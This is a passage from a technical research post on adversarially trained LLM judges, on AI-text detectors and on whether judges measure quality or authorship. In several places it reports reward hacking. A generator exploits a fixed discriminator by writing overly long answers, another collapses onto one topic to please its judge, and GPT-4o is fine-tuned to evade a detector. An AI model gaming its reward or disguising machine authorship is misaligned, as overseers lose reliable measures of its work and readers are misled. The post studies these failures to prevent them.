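Most of the untrained judge's error was leniency, since it gave even the weak human critiques an average score of 0.62. It gave the machine-written critiques 0.10 more on average and was about three times as likely to rate them near the top (17 of 58, compared with 4 of 42 human critiques). A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but it comes from a single test set.

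The filter could explain some of the difference. Only the machine critiques had been selected by other judges. If some misleading strength helped them pass, Qwen might overrate them for the same reason. The team considers this possible but describes the selection as weak, partly because nobody had chosen the critiques specifically to fool Qwen. Qwen may also have responded to fluent or confident writing, and the experiment did not separate these explanations.

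After training, no weak critique by either kind of author scored 0.9 or above. The post gives average scores only for the untrained judge, so it is unclear whether the gap in averages also closed.

Training improved the judge's overall ranking of critiques on all five test sets and closed about half the gap between the untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques, which were mainly machine-written, so the judge may have learned to mark down machine style. If models also wrote most of the weak critiques in the training data, a judge can reduce its errors that way without understanding the arguments any better.

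### Rewrites and translations

The team reworded the test critiques and also translated them into Mandarin to check whether the trained judge had merely memorised phrases from the training data. The judge kept its advantage on the rewritten critiques, so it had learned more than those phrases.

Rewording had very little effect on the scores even before training, which suggests that exact wording wasn't why the untrained judge overrated weak critiques. But rewording can preserve other machine habits, such as how a critique orders its points or how confidently it makes them. As the team acknowledges, the test rules out the simplest shortcuts but not all of them.

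The Mandarin results were less consistent, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Stopping training too early may be part of the reason. On one test set, the team trained for longer while using fewer critiques (262 instead of 343). Lower errors are better:

| Language of the critiques | Untrained | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
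| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

With longer training, the judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. Translation removes many English stylistic cues, so this result is better evidence than the results on rewrites that the judge had learned something about content, though it comes from only one test set.

The experiment resembles one round of the adversarial pool, in which judges filter text, experts rate it and a judge is trained on the results. But the filter used judges other than the one being trained, and there was no second round. The team hopes to train generators with this judge eventually and expects them to find ways to exploit it. The generators' output would be a harder test than critiques written before the judge existed.

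### Training a discriminator alongside the generator

Other methods run the loop much faster, updating the judge every few training steps. The judge is a discriminator, a model that learns to distinguish good example texts from a generator's outputs. The generator learns to write text that the discriminator classifies as a good example.

Let D be the probability a discriminator gives to a text being human. For one human text and one machine text, the standard loss is:

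loss = −log D(human text) − log(1 − D(machine text))

| D for human text | D for machine text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.53 |

In the last row, the discriminator almost fully accepts the machine text, and this error accounts for most of the loss. The push to lower a machine text's score is proportional to the score D, so it is three times as strong at 0.9 as at 0.3. The loss therefore concentrates on machine text that the discriminator accepts. The adversarial pool has the same effect because it selects such text as training examples.

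Three recent methods use this idea:

- **VARL** (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. An output must first pass a separate check, such as running a program's tests. If it passes, its reward is D, and otherwise the reward is zero.
- **RAL** (Reinforced Adversarial Learning) comes from Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. It has no separate check of quality, so the reward for any properly formatted answer is D.
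- **GAD** (Generative Adversarial Distillation) comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. It trains a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, with GPT-5-Chat's answers as the good examples. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the discriminator only has to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the small model's answer to the same prompt.

VARL's story experiment is the most relevant to LLM judges, because a story passed the check when a Gemini model preferred it to a human one. When the judge's verdict was the only reward, the generator learned a narrow style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. Adding the discriminator kept the stories closer to the human range. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, preferred VARL's stories to the human ones 22% of the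 time, up from 2%. Training on the judge's verdict alone did only slightly better.

RAL's hardest task was to write an abstract for a US medical research grant from the grant's title. PhD-level biomedical readers then tried to pick out the machine abstract when shown it next to a real one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, 44% for the same model before training, and 21% to 37% for three frontier models. Five LLM judges chose wrongly less often, 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% for the others. Readers who couldn't tell which abstract was real didn't necessarily find the two equally good, and the machine abstracts described research that nobody had proposed.

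### Forgetting and cycling

Training a generator and a discriminator against each other can keep changing both models without improving the writing. Suppose the generator relies on stock phrases. The discriminator learns to reject them, so the generator switches to elaborate similes, and the discriminator learns to reject those. By then the discriminator has seen hundreds of batches with few stock phrases and may no longer penalise them, which is called forgetting. The generator can then go back to stock phrases, which is called cycling.

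Mixing old outputs into the training data helps to prevent the discriminator from forgetting how to reject them. If examples with stock phrases keep appearing, the discriminator has to reject those as well as the generator's newer habits. The store of past outputs is called a replay buffer.

Each VARL training batch contains 512 machine texts, half from each of two buffers. One buffer holds the most recent outputs. The other holds a roughly random sample of every output so far that passed the check, so an output from the first day of training has about the same chance of being in it as one from yesterday. If a tenth of those outputs had a certain habit, about 26 of the 256 texts this buffer supplies to a batch would have it too.

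RAL used a buffer only for the grant abstracts. Each update included 512 old outputs, drawn from the latest 500 batches. After 2,000 steps, this window covered only the last quarter of training, so it would no longer include a habit that had disappeared earlier.

VARL and RAL store outputs whether or not the discriminator accepted them, so their buffers include obvious failures. An adversarial pool would keep only the machine text that earlier judges wrongly accepted, which is rarer and more useful. It should therefore need fewer examples to keep later judges from repeating an old mistake. However, a later judge could start accepting text with a flaw that earlier judges always caught, since the pool would contain no examples chosen for that flaw. Including some ordinary old outputs would guard against this.

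The evidence that buffers prevent forgetting is suggestive but weak. During the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new outputs repeatedly fell and recovered while its accuracy on old outputs stayed high, as one would expect if training on new tricks didn't reduce its ability to detect old ones. But most of the old outputs had probably been in its training data, so the high accuracy on them could partly be memorisation. Bou and colleagues also did not report a grant run without the buffer. Accuracy similarly rose and fell in their experiment with biomedical abstracts, which had no buffer, so old outputs don't seem necessary for the judge to recover.

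In their analysis, Damani and colleagues varied the reward, the features the discriminator saw and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but not the buffers. A direct test would be to train the same judge with and without old examples, then compare the two versions on unseen outputs from earlier generators.

### What the ablations show

The clearest result is that a judge should keep learning while the generator trains on its scores. In GAD, a generator trained with a fixed discriminator began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing very long answers. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

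Bou and colleagues trained a generator to write research abstracts that passed as real, using a fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They told the judge in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of its 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a Qwen judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and their variety recovered after an initial drop. The two judges also differed in model and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued learning.

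These are the main numerical ablations. The GAD scores are GPT-4o's ratings on one test set, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. For RAL, the multiplication figures are the share of correct answers, and the puzzle figures are average rewards. A puzzle solution earns 1 if it passes the test and 0.2 if it is readable but fails.

| Method and task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, 7-billion generator | Skip the discriminator's initial training | 50.8 | 49.0 |
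| GAD, 7-billion generator | Skip the generator's initial training | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| GAD, 3-billion generator | Replace the Bradley-Terry loss with the standard loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| GAD, 3-billion generator | Enlarge the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters | 48.9 | 47.8 |
| GAD, 7-billion generator | Enlarge the discriminator from 7 to 14 billion parameters | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| RAL, multiplication | Enlarge the judge from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 86.1% | 94.9% |
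| RAL, number puzzles | Enlarge the judge from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters | 0.718 | 0.878 |

Larger judges helped RAL but slightly hurt GAD, possibly because a discriminator can become too strong for its generator. If the discriminator confidently rejects everything the generator writes, all the rewards are close to zero and barely distinguish better attempts from worse ones. RAL guards against this by skipping most of the judge's updates when the judge is too accurate, whereas GAD updates its discriminator at every step. Another possible reason is that RAL's tasks, unlike GAD's, had exact answers, which a larger judge may be better at checking.

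When VARL's discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the team instead gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. An adversarial pool would carry the same risk if its human and machine texts differed in length or layout, so the two should match on such features before training starts.

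### Better generators, not better judges

Most of these methods use the judge as a means of improving a generator:

| Method | Texts treated as good | What it aims to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning judge | Critiques with high expert ratings | The judge |
| DynamicRubric | Answers ranked by quality | The judge and the generator |
| Prompt revision for greetings | Greetings labelled as good | The generator |
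| VARL | Mostly human text | The generator |
| RAL | Reference answers, such as real grant abstracts | The generator |
| GAD | GPT-5-Chat's answers | The generator |

Whether training aims to improve the generator or the judge affects how useful the finished judge would be for grading essays or reviewing papers. VARL skips discriminator updates when the discriminator classifies at least 80% of the latest outputs correctly, because a stronger one would be less helpful to the generator. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with a model that plays chords to a live melody, updating the discriminator only once the model has caught up with it. Someone who wants the best possible judge has no reason to skip updates like this.

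GAD's discriminator would be unsuitable for reducing a preference for machine text, because it learns to reward text that resembles GPT-5-Chat's. VARL and RAL label every generator output as the negative example, without a reader confirming that it is worse than the human or reference text. Their discriminators are therefore trained to reject the generator's output even when it is as good as that text.

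## Testing whether a trained judge measures quality or authorship

A judge trained on human text labelled good and machine text labelled bad can succeed by detecting authorship. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this shortcut as long as the human texts are better. The judge fails later, when it is given good machine text or bad human text.

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) wanted to train a reward model from examples of good answers, without anyone comparing answers. The obvious method treats these as positive examples and the generator's own answers as negative ones. They warned that the reward model might learn trivial differences between the two sources, such as a favourite verb or layout, instead of quality. GPT-4 wrote the good answers in their experiments, so the problem can arise even when models wrote both sets of answers.

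They solved this by fine-tuning the generator on the good answers, then using its new outputs as positive examples and its old outputs as negative ones. The two versions write in mostly the same way, so the differences between their outputs should mainly reflect what the fine-tuning taught. A reward model trained on these examples picked better drafts than reward models trained with GPT-4's answers as positives did, as scored by separate reward models. But the method assumes that fine-tuning improves the generator. In POLARIS, imitating human stories sharply lowered a model's scores, so this method would have taught a judge to prefer the worse stories.

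### What the best discriminator learns

The standard discriminator loss shows why the shortcut is so attractive. Take a particular text x. Let p_human(x) be the probability that a human writes it in response to a given prompt, and p_machine(x) the probability that the generator does. With equal numbers of human and machine texts in training, x contributes this much to the average loss:

loss(x) = −p_human(x) × log D(x) − p_machine(x) × log(1 − D(x))

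The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to D(x) is zero:

−p_human(x) / D(x) + p_machine(x) / (1 − D(x)) = 0

Rearranging gives the optimal discriminator, a result that Sun and van der Schaar credit to Goodfellow and colleagues (2014):

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_machine(x))

Quality doesn't appear in the formula. It affects D only to the extent that humans and the generator produce good text at different rates. Here are two invented essays on why bread rises, with the rates at which each source writes essays like them:

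| Essay | Humans | Generator | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate, in the generator's usual tidy style | 2 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Rambling, and wrong about which gas yeast gives off | 30 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.94 |

The discriminator rejects the good machine essay and accepts the bad human one, and by its own loss function it is right both times.

Switching to the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't help. If the human text wins every training pair, the score that minimises the loss is log(p_human(x) / p_machine(x)), plus any constant. The good essay then scores −2.2 and the bad one +2.7, ignoring the constant, so the judge would give the bad essay a 99% probability of winning.

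Real judges don't reach the optimum this formula describes, but more training and a larger model move them towards it. Some may learn about quality on the way.

### The four-cell test

A test that distinguishes judges of quality from judges of authorship needs both good and bad texts from humans and from machines. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 texts and, as often happens, humans wrote most of the good ones. One judge tracks quality imperfectly, accepting 80% of the good texts and 20% of the bad ones. Another accepts every human-written text and rejects every machine-written one.

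| Cell | Texts | Quality judge accepts | Authorship judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good human | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| Bad human | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Good machine | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Bad machine | 400 | 80 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | | 800 | 800 |

Both judges are 80% accurate. The gap between their overall acceptance rates for human and machine text is also misleading, because the quality judge accepts 68% of the human texts and 32% of the machine ones despite having no interest in authorship. Only the rates within each cell separate the judges, and two averages summarise them:

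quality effect = average of (good − bad) for human texts and for machine texts

authorship effect = average of (human − machine) for good texts and for bad texts

The quality judge has a quality effect of 60 points and an authorship effect of zero, while the authorship judge has a quality effect of zero and an authorship effect of 100 points.

Most trained judges will probably fall in between. Suppose a third judge accepts 90% of good human texts, 50% of bad human ones, 60% of good machine ones and 10% of bad machine ones. Its overall accuracy on the same 1,000 texts is 83%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it over the quality judge. But its authorship effect is 35 points. If each cell had the same number of texts, its accuracy would fall to 72.5%, while the quality judge's would stay at 80%.

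With 100 texts in each cell, the 95% interval for either effect is at most about 10 points each way. Finding enough good machine texts and bad human texts is harder, because both are rare. The good machine texts could be ones that the judge accepted and readers confirmed as good while building an adversarial pool. The bad human texts could be weak student essays or rejected submissions. All four cells should match in topic and length. The good human texts should also be no better than the good machine texts, or a real difference in quality will look like an authorship effect.

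Readers who don't know who wrote the texts have to judge their quality, and asking them a vague question won't be enough. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors labelled news articles and short answers as "slop" or not, meaning low-quality text that seems machine-made. The editors agreed on the overall label about as often as chance would predict, although they highlighted many of the same passages as faulty. They also marked faults in human-written articles. It would therefore be safer to ask about specific faults and keep only the texts on which several readers agree. Language models are poor substitutes for human readers in this task. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero after allowing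 for chance.

### Rewriting, translation, new generators and edits

A good result in the four cells could still depend on the particular texts, so four further checks repeat the test on altered or new material. A judge passes if its quality effect stays high and its authorship effect stays near zero.

| Check | What passing rules out | What the judge could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every text | Particular words and phrases | Structure and choice of ideas |
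| Translate every text | English idiom and punctuation | Structure and choice of ideas |
| Use unseen generators | Habits of the training generators | Habits that all generators share |
| Mix human and machine writing | The share of machine wording | Signs of who had the ideas |

**Rewriting.** One model rewrites the texts in all four cells without changing their content. Rewriting can damage a text, so readers should rate a sample again afterwards. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a paper from the detector company Pangram, studied 19 tools that paraphrase text or disguise machine writing. Even for the best group of tools, GPT-4o rated the rewritten passage more fluent than the original only 26% of the time.

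The conceptual reasoning judge kept its advantage on reworded critiques, but an authorship detector can also keep working on rewritten text. Masrour and colleagues set each detector to flag 5% of human texts by mistake. After rewriting, the share of machine texts caught by the commercial detector GPTZero fell from 99.7% to 60.0%, while the share caught by their own detector fell only from 100% to 98.3%. Their detector had learned to ignore rewriting because its training data included rewritten human and machine texts that kept their original labels. A judge trained this way could give scores that barely change when a text is reworded and still measure only authorship.

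A model can detect machine-generated ideas even in text written by a person. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) included stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a machine 98% of the time.

**Translation** into a second language removes more of the text's surface features, including punctuation habits, but the judge has to read that language well. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated. A judge that fails this check may simply be bad at the language, so the test should include texts originally written in it.

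To test the judge on unseen generators, the developer keeps every model from at least one company out of the training data. If the judge then accepts bad text from those models, it has probably learned the faults of particular generators. If it rejects their good text, it has probably learned something that machine texts share.

Testing a judge on one held-out model isn't enough, because results can differ widely even between models from the same family. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports results for a simple detector that scores text by how predictable it is. The detector ranked text by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as more machine-like than human text in only 3% of comparisons, but in 78% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

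**Edited text.** The developer takes texts with different shares of machine writing and fits:

judge's score = a + b × reader rating + c × share of machine wording

For a judge of quality, c should be close to zero. If people only improve machine drafts, quality and the human share rise together, and the formula can't separate their effects. The test therefore also needs human drafts that a model has improved, and machine drafts that a person has changed without making them better.

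Another test is to compare human-written text before and after professional editing by people. If readers find the edited version better, a judge of quality should score it higher, whereas a judge that measures only authorship should give both versions the same score.

### How well machines recognise machine text

The shortcut is easier to learn when authorship is easy to detect, and for the strongest models it now is. Desai and colleagues gave models one document at a time, without web access or examples, and asked for a list of evidence before the verdict. They tested 72 models on 860 documents. The table shows how often four systems correctly identified who wrote the prose, in percent:

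| System | Human prose, human ideas | Human prose, AI ideas | AI prose, AI ideas | AI prose, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 |
| Pangram 4.1 (detector) | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | not scored |

Fable averaged 94% across the four columns, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and 55% for GPT-4o, from 2024. Fable also named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the poor self-recognition reported in *Know Thyself?* no longer holds for the strongest models. A judge built on such a model can already detect machine text, so training only has to connect that ability to its scores.

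The last column has the weakest results partly because it includes very light edits. In one dataset, the lightest version changes a median of 2% of the words, yet the whole text counts as AI prose. Pangram uses a higher threshold, so the team didn't score it on this group. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, and the team used Pangram's verdicts as the reference for the newest news articles, so agreement with those verdicts is weaker evidence than the results on texts of known origin.

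Dedicated detectors do worse in other tests. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, compared 16 of them on 5,000 texts from ten public sources. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the best detector, their own, caught 64% of the machine texts. Pangram's EditLens caught 58%, and Binoculars, a well-known open detector, caught 1.4%. The sources include texts altered to evade detection, which probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Desai and colleagues.

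Creo and Ranganath also point out that later tests often fail to reproduce published scores. The original paper on the detector Fast-DetectGPT reported that it ranked machine text above human text in 98.9% of comparisons. Three later papers, using other data, found 84%, 55% and 46%.

General-purpose models also change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by a team at Meta, challenged nine models on difficult cases from six datasets. Their verdicts were least stable when they had to decide whether a text was written by a human or a machine. When the challenger repeatedly claimed that three reviewers disagreed, the models changed 71% of their yes-or-no verdicts on authorship within ten turns. Across the datasets with known answers, most changes under pressure were for the worse. The models were older than the best ones in Desai and colleagues' test, and the experiment measured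 stability rather than accuracy.

### False positives for non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 8th-graders, as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025) recounts. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity. Detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and flagged the American essays more often after ChatGPT simplified them, so the detectors were treating plain English as a sign of AI authorship.

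According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its own analysis found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum.

Later results depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 open detectors on about 105,000 manuscripts and other documents by non-native speakers. The documents came from an editing company and dated from 2018 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot. Binoculars flagged practically none of them, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and a detector based on the RoBERTa model flagged 93%. Three simple methods flagged over 99% and a fourth flagged all of them, although this may be because they applied one fixed threshold to every detector. Park, Jeong and Kim tested no commercial products.

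Native speakers had then edited every document. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 32% of the documents, up from 25%, while a detector called MAGE flagged 8%, down from 17%. The paper's tables differ on the size of these shifts but agree on the direction. Humans wrote both versions, so these detectors were partly measuring style. A judge that learns to spot machine text could make the same errors and give low scores to people whose English resembles a machine's.

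The best current systems falsely flag human writing far less often. On 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Rates that low rule out a large bias against any group common in the sample, but they are weak evidence about rare groups. On a set of student essays, many by English learners, Masrour and colleagues' 2025 detector flagged 3.4% of the human work at its normal threshold, and GPTZero flagged 1.5%.

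Small differences in false-positive rates matter because most writers are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector catches 97 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.4%, it also flags about 31 of the 900 human essays, so nearly a quarter of the accused students did nothing wrong. At 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one essay in every 11 batches of this size.

### Is authorship a fair reason to reject a text?

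Some institutions can reasonably reject machine text even when it is excellent. Teachers set essays to find out what students can do, and an essay by a model gives them no information about that. A journal may want an author who understands and can defend every sentence, and a writing competition may exist to reward human writers.

One objection to such a rule is that it's hard to decide how much help from a model to allow. A ban on any text a model has touched would catch a student who accepted a few corrections, and non-native writers could benefit most from that kind of help. Another objection is that detectors make mistakes, and the accusations that follow are hard to answer. Creo and Ranganath imagine a professor who accuses a student because a detector returned "95% AI", then can't explain the verdict at a hearing. Their detector marks the passages behind its verdict, so both sides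 can argue about those passages.

Even a school with a good reason to ban machine text should keep detection separate from grading. If a judge lowers the mark of an essay for sounding machine-written, a student who wrote their own essay sees only a poor grade and doesn't know there is an accusation to contest. A separate check lets the school state its rule, look at drafts and hear the student's side.

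A training reward is different because it scores only texts the generator wrote. Rewarding signs of human authorship can therefore only teach the generator to imitate people, including their mistakes, or to hide that a machine wrote the text. Masrour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on rewrites that their detector had missed. At the normal threshold, the detector then missed about 7% of the model's rewrites, though it had missed none of the original machine texts. But another model judged the rewrite more fluent than the original only 14% of the time.

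Some authorship signal may still be worth using in training. When human writing is clearly better, resemblance to it is an easy way to estimate quality and, as in VARL, can keep a generator's style from narrowing. VARL's separate check limits the risk of using this signal, but the signal becomes less useful as the generator improves.

### When machine text equals expert text

Machine text could match expert text in quality while remaining easy to recognise. Human authorship would then not predict quality, but D could still be close to 0 or 1. If a developer kept labelling the human text as the winner, about half of the labels would be wrong, all in favour of the human text. Training on more of this data would improve the judge's ability to detect machine text but not its ability to judge writing. In the four-cell test with equal cells, the authorship judge's accuracy would be 50%.

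Training could continue on readers' preferences, whether a human or a machine wrote the preferred text. Pairs of two human texts or two machine texts would be especially useful, because the judge can't pick the winner by detecting which text is machine-written. Both texts in a machine pair should come from the same model where possible, or the judge may learn to recognise the better model.

A stronger kind of equality would require the generator to write every possible text exactly as often as experts do. Then p_human(x) = p_machine(x), D is 0.5 for every text, and the discriminator's loss can't fall below 1.39. The judge could no longer learn the shortcut, but it also couldn't learn anything else from authorship labels. RL-XAR's loop should stop at this point.

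Text from prompted frontier models is still far from indistinguishable from human writing, since detectors catch about 97% of it. Fine-tuning on an author's books may bring a generator much closer, because it led expert readers to favour machine excerpts and made those excerpts hard to detect. If machine and human text did become indistinguishable, no detector could do better than guessing, and a school that wanted to know who wrote an essay would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or supervised writing.
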